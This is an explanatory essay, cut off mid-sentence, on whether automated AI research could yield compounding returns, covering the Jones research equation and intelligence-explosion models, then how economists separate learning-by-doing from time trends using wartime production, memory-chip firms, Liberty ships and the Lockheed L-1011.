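# Measuring whether automated AI research yields compounding returns

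## What would it mean for AI research to have compounding returns?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the search for better ways to build AI systems. Researchers design training methods, write the code to implement them, run experiments and decide which results to trust. People used to do all of this, and AI systems now do part of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at the AI company Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

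Returns compound when a process's output goes back in as an input, as when interest is left in a savings account and earns more interest. AI research would have compounding returns if AI's contribution to research produced better AI, which then contributed more, and this loop was strong enough to speed up progress without outside help. Fast progress alone is weak evidence of compounding returns, because AI companies have also been hiring quickly and buying far more chips, and both would bring faster progress even if AI did no research. A loop can also exist but be too weak to speed up progress on its own. Engineers have long used better computer chips to run better chip-design tools, yet the chip industry has still needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

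### The research loop

AI research raises algorithmic efficiency, usually written A, which is the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

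Higher efficiency then leads to more capable models. The usual measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. This approximation may be a bad one. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case they work out, capability stalls once the supply of chips stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

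Finally, more capable models add to research effort, which is the combined input of human labour, AI labour and the compute used for experiments. They can take on tasks that earlier models failed at, and when models need less compute to run, the same chips can run more of them at once. The extra effort raises A again, which completes the loop. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement, but the term has so many meanings that Cunningham and colleagues prefer to define the possible outcomes separately.

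### Four patterns of faster progress

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, and that one year it rises fivefold. At least four things could be going on.

The gain from AI research could be a one-off jump, where a laboratory adopts a saving and growth then returns to its old rate from a higher level. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of training text was a gain of this sort. Another example they give is kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, no programmer, human or AI, can improve it by more than a factor of two. Because AI helps with some parts of model-building much more than with others, they expect "growth spurts" that look strong until the parts it helps less with limit overall progress.

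Progress could also have moved to a faster but constant rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which AI makes the whole course of research run ten times as fast, so each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerous, but the progress curve keeps its shape and the speed-up does not cause a further speed-up.

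Growth in A may also speed up because outside inputs are growing faster. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Steady growth in inputs tends to produce steady growth in A, and when input growth speeds up, so does growth in A, even if AI does none of the research. But AI may be partly responsible for the inputs, because better models earn revenue that buys more chips, as long as new chips keep arriving. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a genuine feedback loop that is already running, though it is slower than the loop through software.

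The remaining case is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even though staff, chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. Laboratories have kept adding staff and chips, so testing whether they have reached this state requires inferring what would happen if they stopped. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference.

| Pattern | Yearly gain in A, years 1 to 5 | If staff and chips stop growing after year 5 |
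|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | ×3, ×3, ×5, ×3, ×3 | Gains shrink |
| Faster constant rate | ×3, ×3, ×5, ×5, ×5 | Gains shrink, or at best hold steady |
| Acceleration from outside inputs | ×3, ×3, ×5, ×7, ×9 | Gains shrink |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | ×3, ×3, ×5, ×7, ×9 | Gains keep growing |

### Full automation

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues answer that it need not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

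A toy model from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how progress can slow down even when AI does all the research. The stock of chips is fixed, and each AI researcher writes one paper a month. At the start there is one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months.

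If each doubling instead took one and a half times as many papers as the last, rather than three times as many, the second doubling would take a month and a half, and every later one would take 75% as long as the one before it. Since doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, progress speeds up only if the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. Either way, full automation would probably bring a burst of speed when it arrived, because AI researchers could soon far outnumber human ones. Forethought guesses that efficiency might go from doubling every six months or so to doubling every month or two. That initial burst doesn't determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

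Compounding returns do not require full automation either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of tasks that complement one another, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. AI can do a growing share of the tasks but never all of them. The people who do the rest limit progress, but as their share shrinks, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and the limit rises. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can substitute for one another, halving the human-only share raises the limit on research output nearly sixfold. Growth can therefore keep accelerating with people still in the process, but only if their share shrinks fast enough and AI labour also becomes cheaper fast enough. This helps with measurement, because researchers can observe those two speeds today but cannot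 observe the date of full automation in advance.

### Elasticity and the Jones equation

Economists describe the strength of links like these with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more research effort makes A rise 0.6% faster, the elasticity of progress with respect to effort is 0.6.

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for research in 1995, with the technology of a whole economy in mind. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it reads:

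dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises, and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. It is normally at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.6, doubling effort makes progress only about 52% faster.

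The exponent β (beta) represents "fishing out", the effect of researchers finding the easy ideas first. With constant effort, A would grow at a constant percentage rate if β were 0, but with β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the one before. Whenever β is above 0, a fixed research effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains, and most industries have kept growing only by adding researchers.

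When AI does the research, L can depend on A. If AI researchers come to need half the computation for the same work, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, this rate rises as A grows. If they are equal, the rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the rate falls.

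Researchers usually state this through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. When effort has been growing steadily, r is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort buys. Above 1 the loop accelerates, and below 1 it fades. The central estimates that Tadepalli lists run from about 0.8 to 4, so they fall on both sides of the line. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. That number passes 1 at the same point but otherwise differs.)

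Assuming that effort grows in proportion to A overstates the feedback while people and experiment compute still make up much of research effort. During that period, a 1% rise in A adds less than 1% to effort, so r has to be correspondingly higher for returns to compound. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold. But the equation as used here also understates the feedback, because it counts only additional AI researchers, not cleverer ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound on what could happen.

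### A worked example

Take β = 0.5. When effort grows in proportion to A, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 and the factor is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the total time is the geometric series 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + ..., which sums to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into about 15 times the length of the first. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and the factor is 2^0.1, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Efficiency still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

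The two cases differ little at first. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 5.6 months in the accelerating case and 6.4 in the slowing one, a gap of about 25 days. By the tenth doubling, the times are 3.2 and 11.2 months. The ratio r determines whether doublings get faster or slower, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly the doubling time changes. For example, with the same r of 1.2 but λ = 1, each doubling would take 89% as long as the one before.

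No real system can stay in the accelerating case forever. Ord lists several limits that could stop it, including the best performance possible from a given kind of chip or family of algorithms, and gaps in the training data. Close to such a limit, more research yields almost no improvement, so r has to fall towards 0, passing below 1 on the way. Acceleration is also limited by the time each cycle takes, because someone has to find an improvement and then train a model that uses it. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more. Laboratories could use part of their efficiency gains to shorten runs, but infinitely many doublings in a finite time would require the length of a cycle to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely to be possible. The growth rate might instead rise from human speed to some much higher machine speed, stay there, and then fall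 as A neared its limit.

The accelerating case is still relevant. Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. Together they take about 7.5 times as long as the first doubling if λ = 0.6, and about 14 times as long if λ = 0.4.

All four patterns can look alike over a short period, as they do in the first three years of the table. Ord adds that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

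## How do experience curves work, and why do they confuse learning with time?

Economists studying factories faced a similar problem long before anyone tried to automate AI research. The more units of a product a firm has made, the less each new one tends to cost, and one explanation is that people learn by making it. If so, production leads to more production, because lower costs attract more buyers and filling their orders brings more learning. But costs may also have fallen because other people invented better machines and materials in the meantime. Economists have often been unable to tell how much each cause contributed, even with decades of data.

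### Wright's aircraft

The engineer Theodore Wright began studying how the cost of aircraft varies with the number built in 1922, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). Wright's "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" (1936) reported that each time the number of aircraft built doubled, the average labour cost of all the aircraft so far fell by the same percentage. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017), in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"*, put the fall at 20%. So if the first 10 aircraft took an average of 100,000 hours of labour each, the first 20 would average 80,000 and the first 40 would average 64,000. Materials and overheads also became cheaper per aircraft. Wright assumed that the design did not change much during production. Later researchers usually use the current cost of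 a unit instead of his running average.

According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright may have had little choice but to count aircraft in sequence. Each one took so long to build, and orders were so small, that measuring monthly output would have meant counting fractions of an aircraft. One of Wright's series covered fewer than 40 aircraft after years of collecting. Other people only later interpreted this running count as a measure of experience.

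Wright listed several causes. Workers became more proficient, fewer changes interrupted them, firms spread machine set-up time over more aircraft, and better tooling let them use less skilled labour. Mishina points out that Adam Smith gave almost the same list in 1776 to explain why a large pin factory makes pins so cheaply, and Smith was writing about the scale of production. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds that only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously about learning, and notes that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. The Boston Consulting Group went further in 1968, asserting that all costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative production, "without limit", and it built its business around the idea. Thompson accepts that the pattern is one of the best documented in economics, but thinks there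 is too little direct evidence that learning causes it.

### The formula

Wright's law, or the experience curve, is usually written

c = a · X^(−b)

where c is the cost of a unit, X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly costs fall. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. An exponent of 0.2 gives a learning rate of 13%, and an exponent of 1 gives 50%.

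Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope −b, log c = log a − b · log X, so a researcher can estimate b by plotting the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates b at 0.38 for solar panels, a learning rate of 23%.

The formula does not include calendar time, so a factory that builds 1,000 aircraft in one year should reach the same cost per aircraft as one that takes ten years. The formula also assumes that the product stays the same. In quite a few of the Indian product lines that Dosi and colleagues studied, prices rose as cumulative production grew, and they suspect that the products were improving.

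### Why a steady trend gives the same line

The main alternative to Wright's law predicts cost from time alone, not from production. Moore's law originally stated that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes a more general version, in which the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time: c = c₀ · e^(−mt), where m is the yearly rate of decline. Interpreted causally, this is an exogenous time trend, meaning that the cost would have fallen whatever the producer did.

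Now suppose that cumulative production has been growing exponentially at a rate g, so that X = X₀ · e^(gt). Anyone who knows X can then work out the date, since t = ln(X/X₀)/g. Putting that into the equation for cost gives

c = c₀ · (X/X₀)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with b = m/g. Nobody in this derivation has learned anything. Costs fell with time, production grew with time, and plotting one against the other gives a perfect experience curve. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

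Solar panels show how closely this can hold. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the price of panels fell by about 12% a year while cumulative production grew by about 32% (these and the other growth rates below are continuous, like continuously compounded interest). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, the same exponent as fitting the curve directly. More years of the same trends would not help separate learning from time, because they would only make the line longer. A trend over time can also be explained as the result of experience. *Moore's Law and Learning-by-Doing* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2002) models Moore's law as a by-product of computer makers' experience.

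Irregular production could in principle separate the two laws, but adding up yearly output to get cumulative production smooths out much of the irregularity. If output surged one year and collapsed the next, costs would fall unevenly under Wright's law but not under Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of growth in cumulative production is approximately the variance of growth in yearly production multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate of production. This factor is about 0.075 when g is 15%, so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in yearly growth would shrink to less than 3 points in the cumulative series. In their data for primary aluminium, the standard deviation drops from about 26 points to 4.

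### A contest on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. The data for each technology covered between 10 and 39 years. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means they fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the cost in later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

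Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law did somewhat worse over long horizons, though the difference was on the border of statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, while Moore's law needs only the date. The comparison therefore gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the amount that firms went on to produce, which a real forecaster would not know.

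Nagy and colleagues checked whether Sahal's explanation accounted for the near-tie. For each technology, they separately measured the rate of cost decline (m), the growth rate of cumulative production (g) and Wright's exponent. The exponents clustered tightly around m/g, and cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The database therefore contained too few exceptions to exponential growth to tell the two laws apart.

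Two of the other formulas are relevant to learning. One predicts cost from yearly production alone, which represents economies of scale. It did worse over short horizons, and Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that learning adds something to scale. Because the difference was small, they think scale matters a good deal too. The other formula includes both cumulative production and time, which could help separate their effects. It fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

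Lafond and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, mostly from the same database, using year-to-year changes in cost instead of levels. Wright's law again did only slightly better than a time trend, even though they too gave it the true future production. An earlier study by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law vastly superior, but both of these larger comparisons found little difference.

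### Nordhaus's argument

A near-tie in forecasting would matter less if researchers could trust an experience curve's exponent. The economist William Nordhaus thought they could not, arguing in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009) that estimates of learning will generally be too high. This worried him because climate-policy models had begun to use experience curves to choose between energy technologies.

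In Nordhaus's model, cost falls for two reasons. Learning lowers it by b · g a year, where g is the growth rate of production. When production grows at a constant rate, cumulative production grows at the same rate. Everything else, including inventions made in other industries, research and development, and economies of scale, lowers cost by h a year. In total, cost falls by h + b · g a year.

A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production alone attributes the whole decline to learning. The slope of the line is the total decline in cost divided by the growth in cumulative production:

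estimated b = (h + b · g)/g = b + h/g

The bias is h/g, and it disappears only when there is no outside progress. Suppose the true b is 0.2, outside progress (h) cuts cost by 3% a year and production (g) grows by 15% a year. Cost then falls by 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 6% a year, and the estimate of b is 0.06/0.15 = 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24% when the true rate is 13%. In the 4.6 years or so that cumulative production takes to double, learning cuts the cost by 13% and outside progress cuts it by another 13%, and the researcher counts both as learning. The estimate also depends on how fast production grows. At 5% growth, the same true exponent would look like 0.8, a learning rate of 43%.

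So far the growth of production has been taken as given, but cheaper goods sell more. Nordhaus therefore adds a demand equation, in which production grows by ε times the rate at which the price falls, plus z. Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, and z is the growth in demand that would have happened at a constant price. Assuming that price falls in line with cost, solving the two equations together gives

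estimated b = (h + b · z)/(ε · h + z)

Nordhaus shows how exogenous technical change can be mistaken for learning. Suppose the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, demand grows 4% a year for reasons other than price (z), and exogenous technical change lowers costs by 1% a year (h). A true learning exponent of 0 would then be estimated as 0.2, and a true exponent of 0.25 would be estimated as 0.4.

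The reverse causality is easiest to see when z = 0. Production then grows only because the price falls, and the estimated exponent is 1/ε whatever the true exponent is. If ε is 2, a researcher would find a learning rate of 29% even in an industry where nobody had learned anything. That figure would reflect only how buyers responded when outside progress lowered the price.

The bias Nordhaus describes inflates b as long as ε · b is below 1, which he expects for goods with an elasticity below about 4. ε · b also measures the strength of the factory's feedback loop, because a 1% rise in cumulative production lowers the price by b% through learning, and the lower price raises sales by ε · b%. If ε · b were above 1, the loop would accelerate by itself, just as AI research would if r were above 1. An inflated b therefore makes the loop look stronger than it is. In the worked example above, with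 an elasticity of 2, the loop would appear to have a strength of 0.8 when its true strength was 0.4.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains that adding time to the regression as a second explanation can work in principle if demand does not depend on price. In practice, cumulative production usually rises so smoothly that it is almost indistinguishable from time, which makes the estimates very imprecise. If demand does depend on price, there is a further difficulty, because any chance fall in cost also raises sales. The paper cites a simulation by Thompson in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that lasted for a while. Experience-curve regressions on the simulated data still found an effect of experience.

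### Two tests on American data

Nordhaus first tried the remedy on productivity data for the American business sector outside farming from 1948 to 2007, with cumulative output constructed back to 1800. With cumulative output as the only explanation, the learning exponent was 0.278, which implies a believable learning rate of about 18%. When he added a time trend, the exponent jumped to 2.149, which would mean that costs fall by 77% with each doubling of cumulative output. The margin of error also grew almost thirtyfold. Since actual productivity rose by only about 1% a year, an exponent this high implies that productivity would have fallen by roughly 7% a year without learning.

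For the second test, Nordhaus used 34 industries with well-measured output and prices, including farming, textiles, trucking and computers. He compared hourly wages with product prices to estimate how fast costs had fallen. When he assumed no outside progress, only 4 of the 34 exponents were in the range he considers plausible, between 0 and 0.5. The median was 1.16 and the highest was 10.1. When he allowed for outside progress, the new exponents had almost no correlation with the first set (0.009).

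The h/g formula predicts very high exponents for industries that grow slowly but benefit from progress elsewhere. Milk is an extreme example in the data of Lafond and colleagues. Its cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year, so an improvement of 2% a year gives an exponent of about 2.6 and a learning rate of 83%.

These tests are harsher for a whole industry than for a single product in a single factory, because an industry mixes many products and may learn in many different ways. Nordhaus shows that industry-level estimates should equal the average of the underlying exponents under certain conditions, one of which is that faster-growing activities do not have systematically higher learning rates. The results are good evidence that the usual estimates are fragile, but they do not show that learning is small, and an exponent of 2.149 is no more reliable than one of 0.278.

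### Forecasting without knowing the cause

Defenders of experience curves can reply that a forecaster does not need to know the cause. If costs and production have both followed steady trends, and both trends continue, the curve will forecast costs correctly even if none of the saving came from experience. The hindcasts support this. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied Moore's law to 53 technologies and found that they could also predict the typical size of the forecast errors. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is as good as Wright's law for business-as-usual forecasts and more convenient, since it does not require a forecast of production.

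The reply fails when something changes how fast production grows. In all three invented industries in the table, cumulative production has grown by 15% a year and cost has fallen by 6% a year, so a researcher would estimate the same exponent, 0.4, for each.

| True exponent | Outside progress per year | Fall in cost at 15% growth | Fall in cost at 30% growth | Fall in cost at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
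| 0 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 6% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 6% | 12% | 2% |

While growth stays at 15%, it doesn't matter which industry the forecaster is looking at. If a subsidy doubles the growth rate, the curve predicts that cost will fall by 12% a year, which is right for the last industry, too optimistic for the second and twice the true figure for the first. A slump produces the opposite error. Nagy and colleagues make the same point about solar power, where cumulative production had been doubling roughly every three years. If that pace suddenly increased, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Sudden changes in growth are also the best opportunities to learn which law is right, and economists have looked for them in wartime production and memory chips. AI laboratories have had few so far because their staff and computing power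 have mostly grown together along fairly steady trends, so estimates of research returns are exposed to the same bias.

The mistake becomes expensive when it guides policy. A model that attributes falling costs to learning assumes that each unit built today lowers the cost of every later unit. Nordhaus calculates that with an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, such a model puts the full cost of an extra unit 39–51% below its current production cost. If the progress came from outside, those savings do not exist, and policy based on the model will direct money towards the technologies whose learning rates researchers have overestimated most.

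## How have other industries separated learning from time trends?

Economists have separated learning from time trends by studying sudden changes in production at wartime factories and in a struggling airliner programme, and by comparing makers of memory chips. If experience lowers costs, a firm that has made more chips than its rivals by a given date should have lower costs, while a pure time trend would produce no difference.

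### Wartime orders

During the Second World War, the American government ordered weapons to meet the needs of its forces and allies, and factory output rose and fell with those needs. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, by Lafond and colleagues, treats this as a natural experiment. When orders do not depend on price, a chance fall in cost cannot raise sales, which removes the reverse causality in Nordhaus's model.

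Price had little influence on orders. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940 there were 12 official criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 there were three: fast delivery, keeping the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Cost could still affect orders, since the forces could favour the cheaper of two similar planes, and an efficient supplier could hope for repeat business. But most manufacturers were working near full capacity, so the government had little room to pick the cheapest.

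The war also weakened the link between experience and time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. Labour per car kept falling more or less throughout. That counts against economies of scale as the explanation, but a time trend could produce the same pattern, so one product is not enough to separate learning from time.

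Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. One has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles. Another has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, and the last has monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. They then estimated

Δlog c = −m − b · Δlog X

where Δ is the change over a period, m is the time trend and the other symbols are those of Wright's law. Every product ages by one month each month, but some gain much more experience than others. If costs fall just as quickly for products that gain little, the regression attributes the fall to m. If they fall faster where experience grows faster, it attributes the difference to b. The method assumes that all products in a dataset share the same m and b.

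It also requires an estimate of experience before the war, because a firm may have filled orders before its first wartime one. Lafond and colleagues estimated this by category. For aircraft, they assumed that prior experience with each model equaled 20% of its wartime output, because American factories had built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it.

| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to time trend |
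|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore each explained roughly half of the decline, a conclusion Lafond and colleagues kept in the 2022 published version. Adding a time trend lowered the learning rates moderately, whereas it produced absurd rates in Nordhaus's data.

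The even split between experience and time is less certain than the finding that both mattered. When Lafond and colleagues analysed the levels of labour hours instead of monthly changes, the time trend was only 5–7% a year, compared with about 29% in their preferred version. In the contract-price data, neither experience nor time was statistically significant when the equation included both, and the effect of experience disappeared when each branch was allowed its own trend. Other assumptions about pre-war experience often gave time a larger share, up to about 70%. The study also lacked monthly figures for research spending on each product, so "experience" here covers anything that grew with a product's output, including research.

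Repeating this elsewhere would require a large change in demand unrelated to costs, preferably both a rise and a fall, and a product that stayed much the same. Wartime factories mostly built fixed designs, but many industries that use experience curves today keep changing what they make.

### Firms and generations of memory chips

In peacetime, researchers can separate learning from time trends by comparing producers. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studies dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chips in computers. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, but with practice the failure rate can fall below 10%. The paper uses data on quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, across seven generations of chip.

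Firms entered at different times and grew at different speeds, so their experience differed within the same quarter. Every firm's experience also started over with each new product generation, so it did not simply rise with time. Irwin and Klenow allowed for permanent differences between firms so that they would not mistake a company that was always efficient for one that had learned.

They had no data on costs, however, and had to infer them from market shares. All chips of one generation sell at essentially the same price, whoever makes them. In a standard model where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the firm with lower costs sells more, and its cost is

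cost = price · (1 − s/ε)

where s is its market share and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which they took to be 1.8. A firm with 18% of the market would have a cost equal to 90% of the price, and a firm with 9% would have a cost equal to 95%. "Cost" here means the cost of one more chip minus the future savings from the experience of making it, because a firm that expects to learn may sell early chips at a loss.

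To find out who learned from whom, they built each firm's experience from three kinds of output:

experience = own + α · (other firms in the same country) + γ · (firms abroad)

Firms would learn only from their own production if α and γ were 0, and equally from every firm's production if both were 1. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned about three times as much from one of its own chips as from a rival's, whether or not the rival was in the same country. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so firms gained more experience in total from others' production than from their own.

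A researcher who studied only one firm might mistake the effect of its rivals' production for a time trend, because the firm's costs would fall even when it produced little.

Experience with one generation of chips usually helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found substantial carry-over in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. They found weak carry-over to the 64K generation, which is consistent with seven firms entering the market at that generation without earlier experience.

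The average learning rate was about 20%, close to what a simple regression of price on world output gives for the same chips. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend as a check, the average fell only to 18%. The rate stayed close to 20% for most older generations but changed much more for the newest ones. It fell from 18% to 1% for 1M chips and from 16% to 7% for 16M chips, and rose from 19% to 32% for 4M chips. The 16M chip had been on sale for only six quarters when the data ended.

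When costs are inferred from market shares, a deliberate cut in output can look like a rise in costs. In 1986 the United States and Japan made an agreement under which the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to cut output. In Irwin and Klenow's model, this looks like a rise of about 25% in Japanese firms' costs for two generations of chip. Irwin and Klenow could correct for the agreement because they knew about it, but any other reason for a firm to hold back or expand would distort the estimates in the same way.

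The approach therefore needs output records from several producers over several product cycles, plus either the producers' actual costs or a convincing theory of how they compete.

### Instruments and competing products

Comparing firms does not fully remove reverse causality. If luck lowers a chipmaker's costs for several years, the chipmaker will also sell more and gain more experience.

The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects costs only by changing production. A researcher first estimates how much of the change in production comes from the instrument, then checks whether costs change with that part. If a boom in computer sales raises chipmakers' cumulative output by 10%, and chip costs fall by 3%, b is about 0.3. One firm's luck cannot explain the fall, because luck at a chip factory did not cause the boom. But the estimate would be wrong if the boom also led chipmakers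 to spend more on research.

Irwin and Klenow used computer output in the United States and Japan, exchange rates and several other variables as instruments. Learning rates again averaged 20%, ranging from 10% to 27%, but the estimates of learning between firms became very imprecise. For 256K chips, α was 2.3 with a standard error of 3.2. The more precise figures above come from a version that needed no instruments because it made a stronger assumption about how experience affects costs. The instruments also included a time trend, which is suitable only if costs have no trend of their own.

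Another approach is to model demand in more detail. *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (Siebert, 2010) points out that most chipmakers sell several generations at once. Of the 23 firms that made 256K chips, 16 also made both the generation before and the generation after. Producing more of one chip takes sales from the others, which gives firms a reason to produce less. If they produce a lot anyway, they must expect a larger benefit from learning than a model that ignores this effect would imply.

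Siebert estimated learning at around 20%, using shipments up to 1996 and data on wages, energy, silicon prices and demand for electronics. This was around 10% higher than when the model treated each generation separately. Irwin and Klenow also estimated 20%, but without this correction, so the two studies support each other less than the matching figures suggest. When researchers can't observe costs directly, their estimate of the learning rate depends partly on what they assume firms are trying to do.

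### Liberty ships and missing capital

Even with independent orders and a good instrument, researchers cannot isolate the effect of learning if another input grows whenever production does. The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The labour hours needed per ship fell steeply, and an influential 1965 study by Leonard Rapping attributed this to learning by workers and organisations.

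Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to reconstruct how much the yards had invested in equipment. Including this investment changed the estimated learning rate considerably. In Lafond and colleagues' summary, earlier work had largely overestimated learning, and labour productivity rose mostly because workers had more equipment. Thompson also found evidence that yards achieved part of the gain by building worse ships.

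The error is easy to calculate. Suppose that labour per ship falls by b% for each 1% rise in cumulative production and by k% for each 1% rise in equipment, and that yards add j% more equipment for each 1% rise in cumulative production. A researcher who leaves out equipment will find

estimated b = b + k · j

With invented values of 0.2 for b, 0.4 for k and 0.5 for j, the estimate is 0.4, and a true learning rate of 13% looks like 24%. The error is as large as in the earlier example of outside progress, but adding a time trend would not remove it, because the equipment follows production rather than time.

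The wartime study has the same weakness. Labour hours in its data fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs, which Lafond and colleagues think may be partly due to new equipment and the large number of aircraft in the labour data. Mishina studied one Boeing B-17 bomber plant in Seattle and could account for its equipment. Productivity stopped improving when the plant reduced production, so Mishina rejected cumulative production as the cause of the gains. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern across their wider sample.

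Dosi and colleagues describe the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2% a year over 15 years with no new investment. New machinery at the plant therefore can't explain the gains, but they could have come from practice or from ideas developed elsewhere.

To avoid Thompson's problem, a researcher needs to record every important input, including those a firm pays for from a separate budget, and to measure quality. At an AI laboratory, computing power would be the obvious counterpart to shipyard equipment.

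### Forgetting

Wright's law measures experience by cumulative production, which never falls and counts a unit made ten years ago as much as one made last month. If workers leave and skills fade, this is the wrong measure.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard examined the Lockheed L-1011, an airliner that sold badly. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, at rates from 4 to 42 a year. The first 112 fitted an ordinary experience curve with a learning rate of 30%, and by the end of that run each plane took about a sixth as much labour as the first. After that, labour per plane rose. When Benkard added calendar time to the ordinary curve, the estimated learning rate rose to 53% and the time trend implied that Lockheed's technology had been getting worse.

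Benkard replaced cumulative production with a stock of experience that fades:

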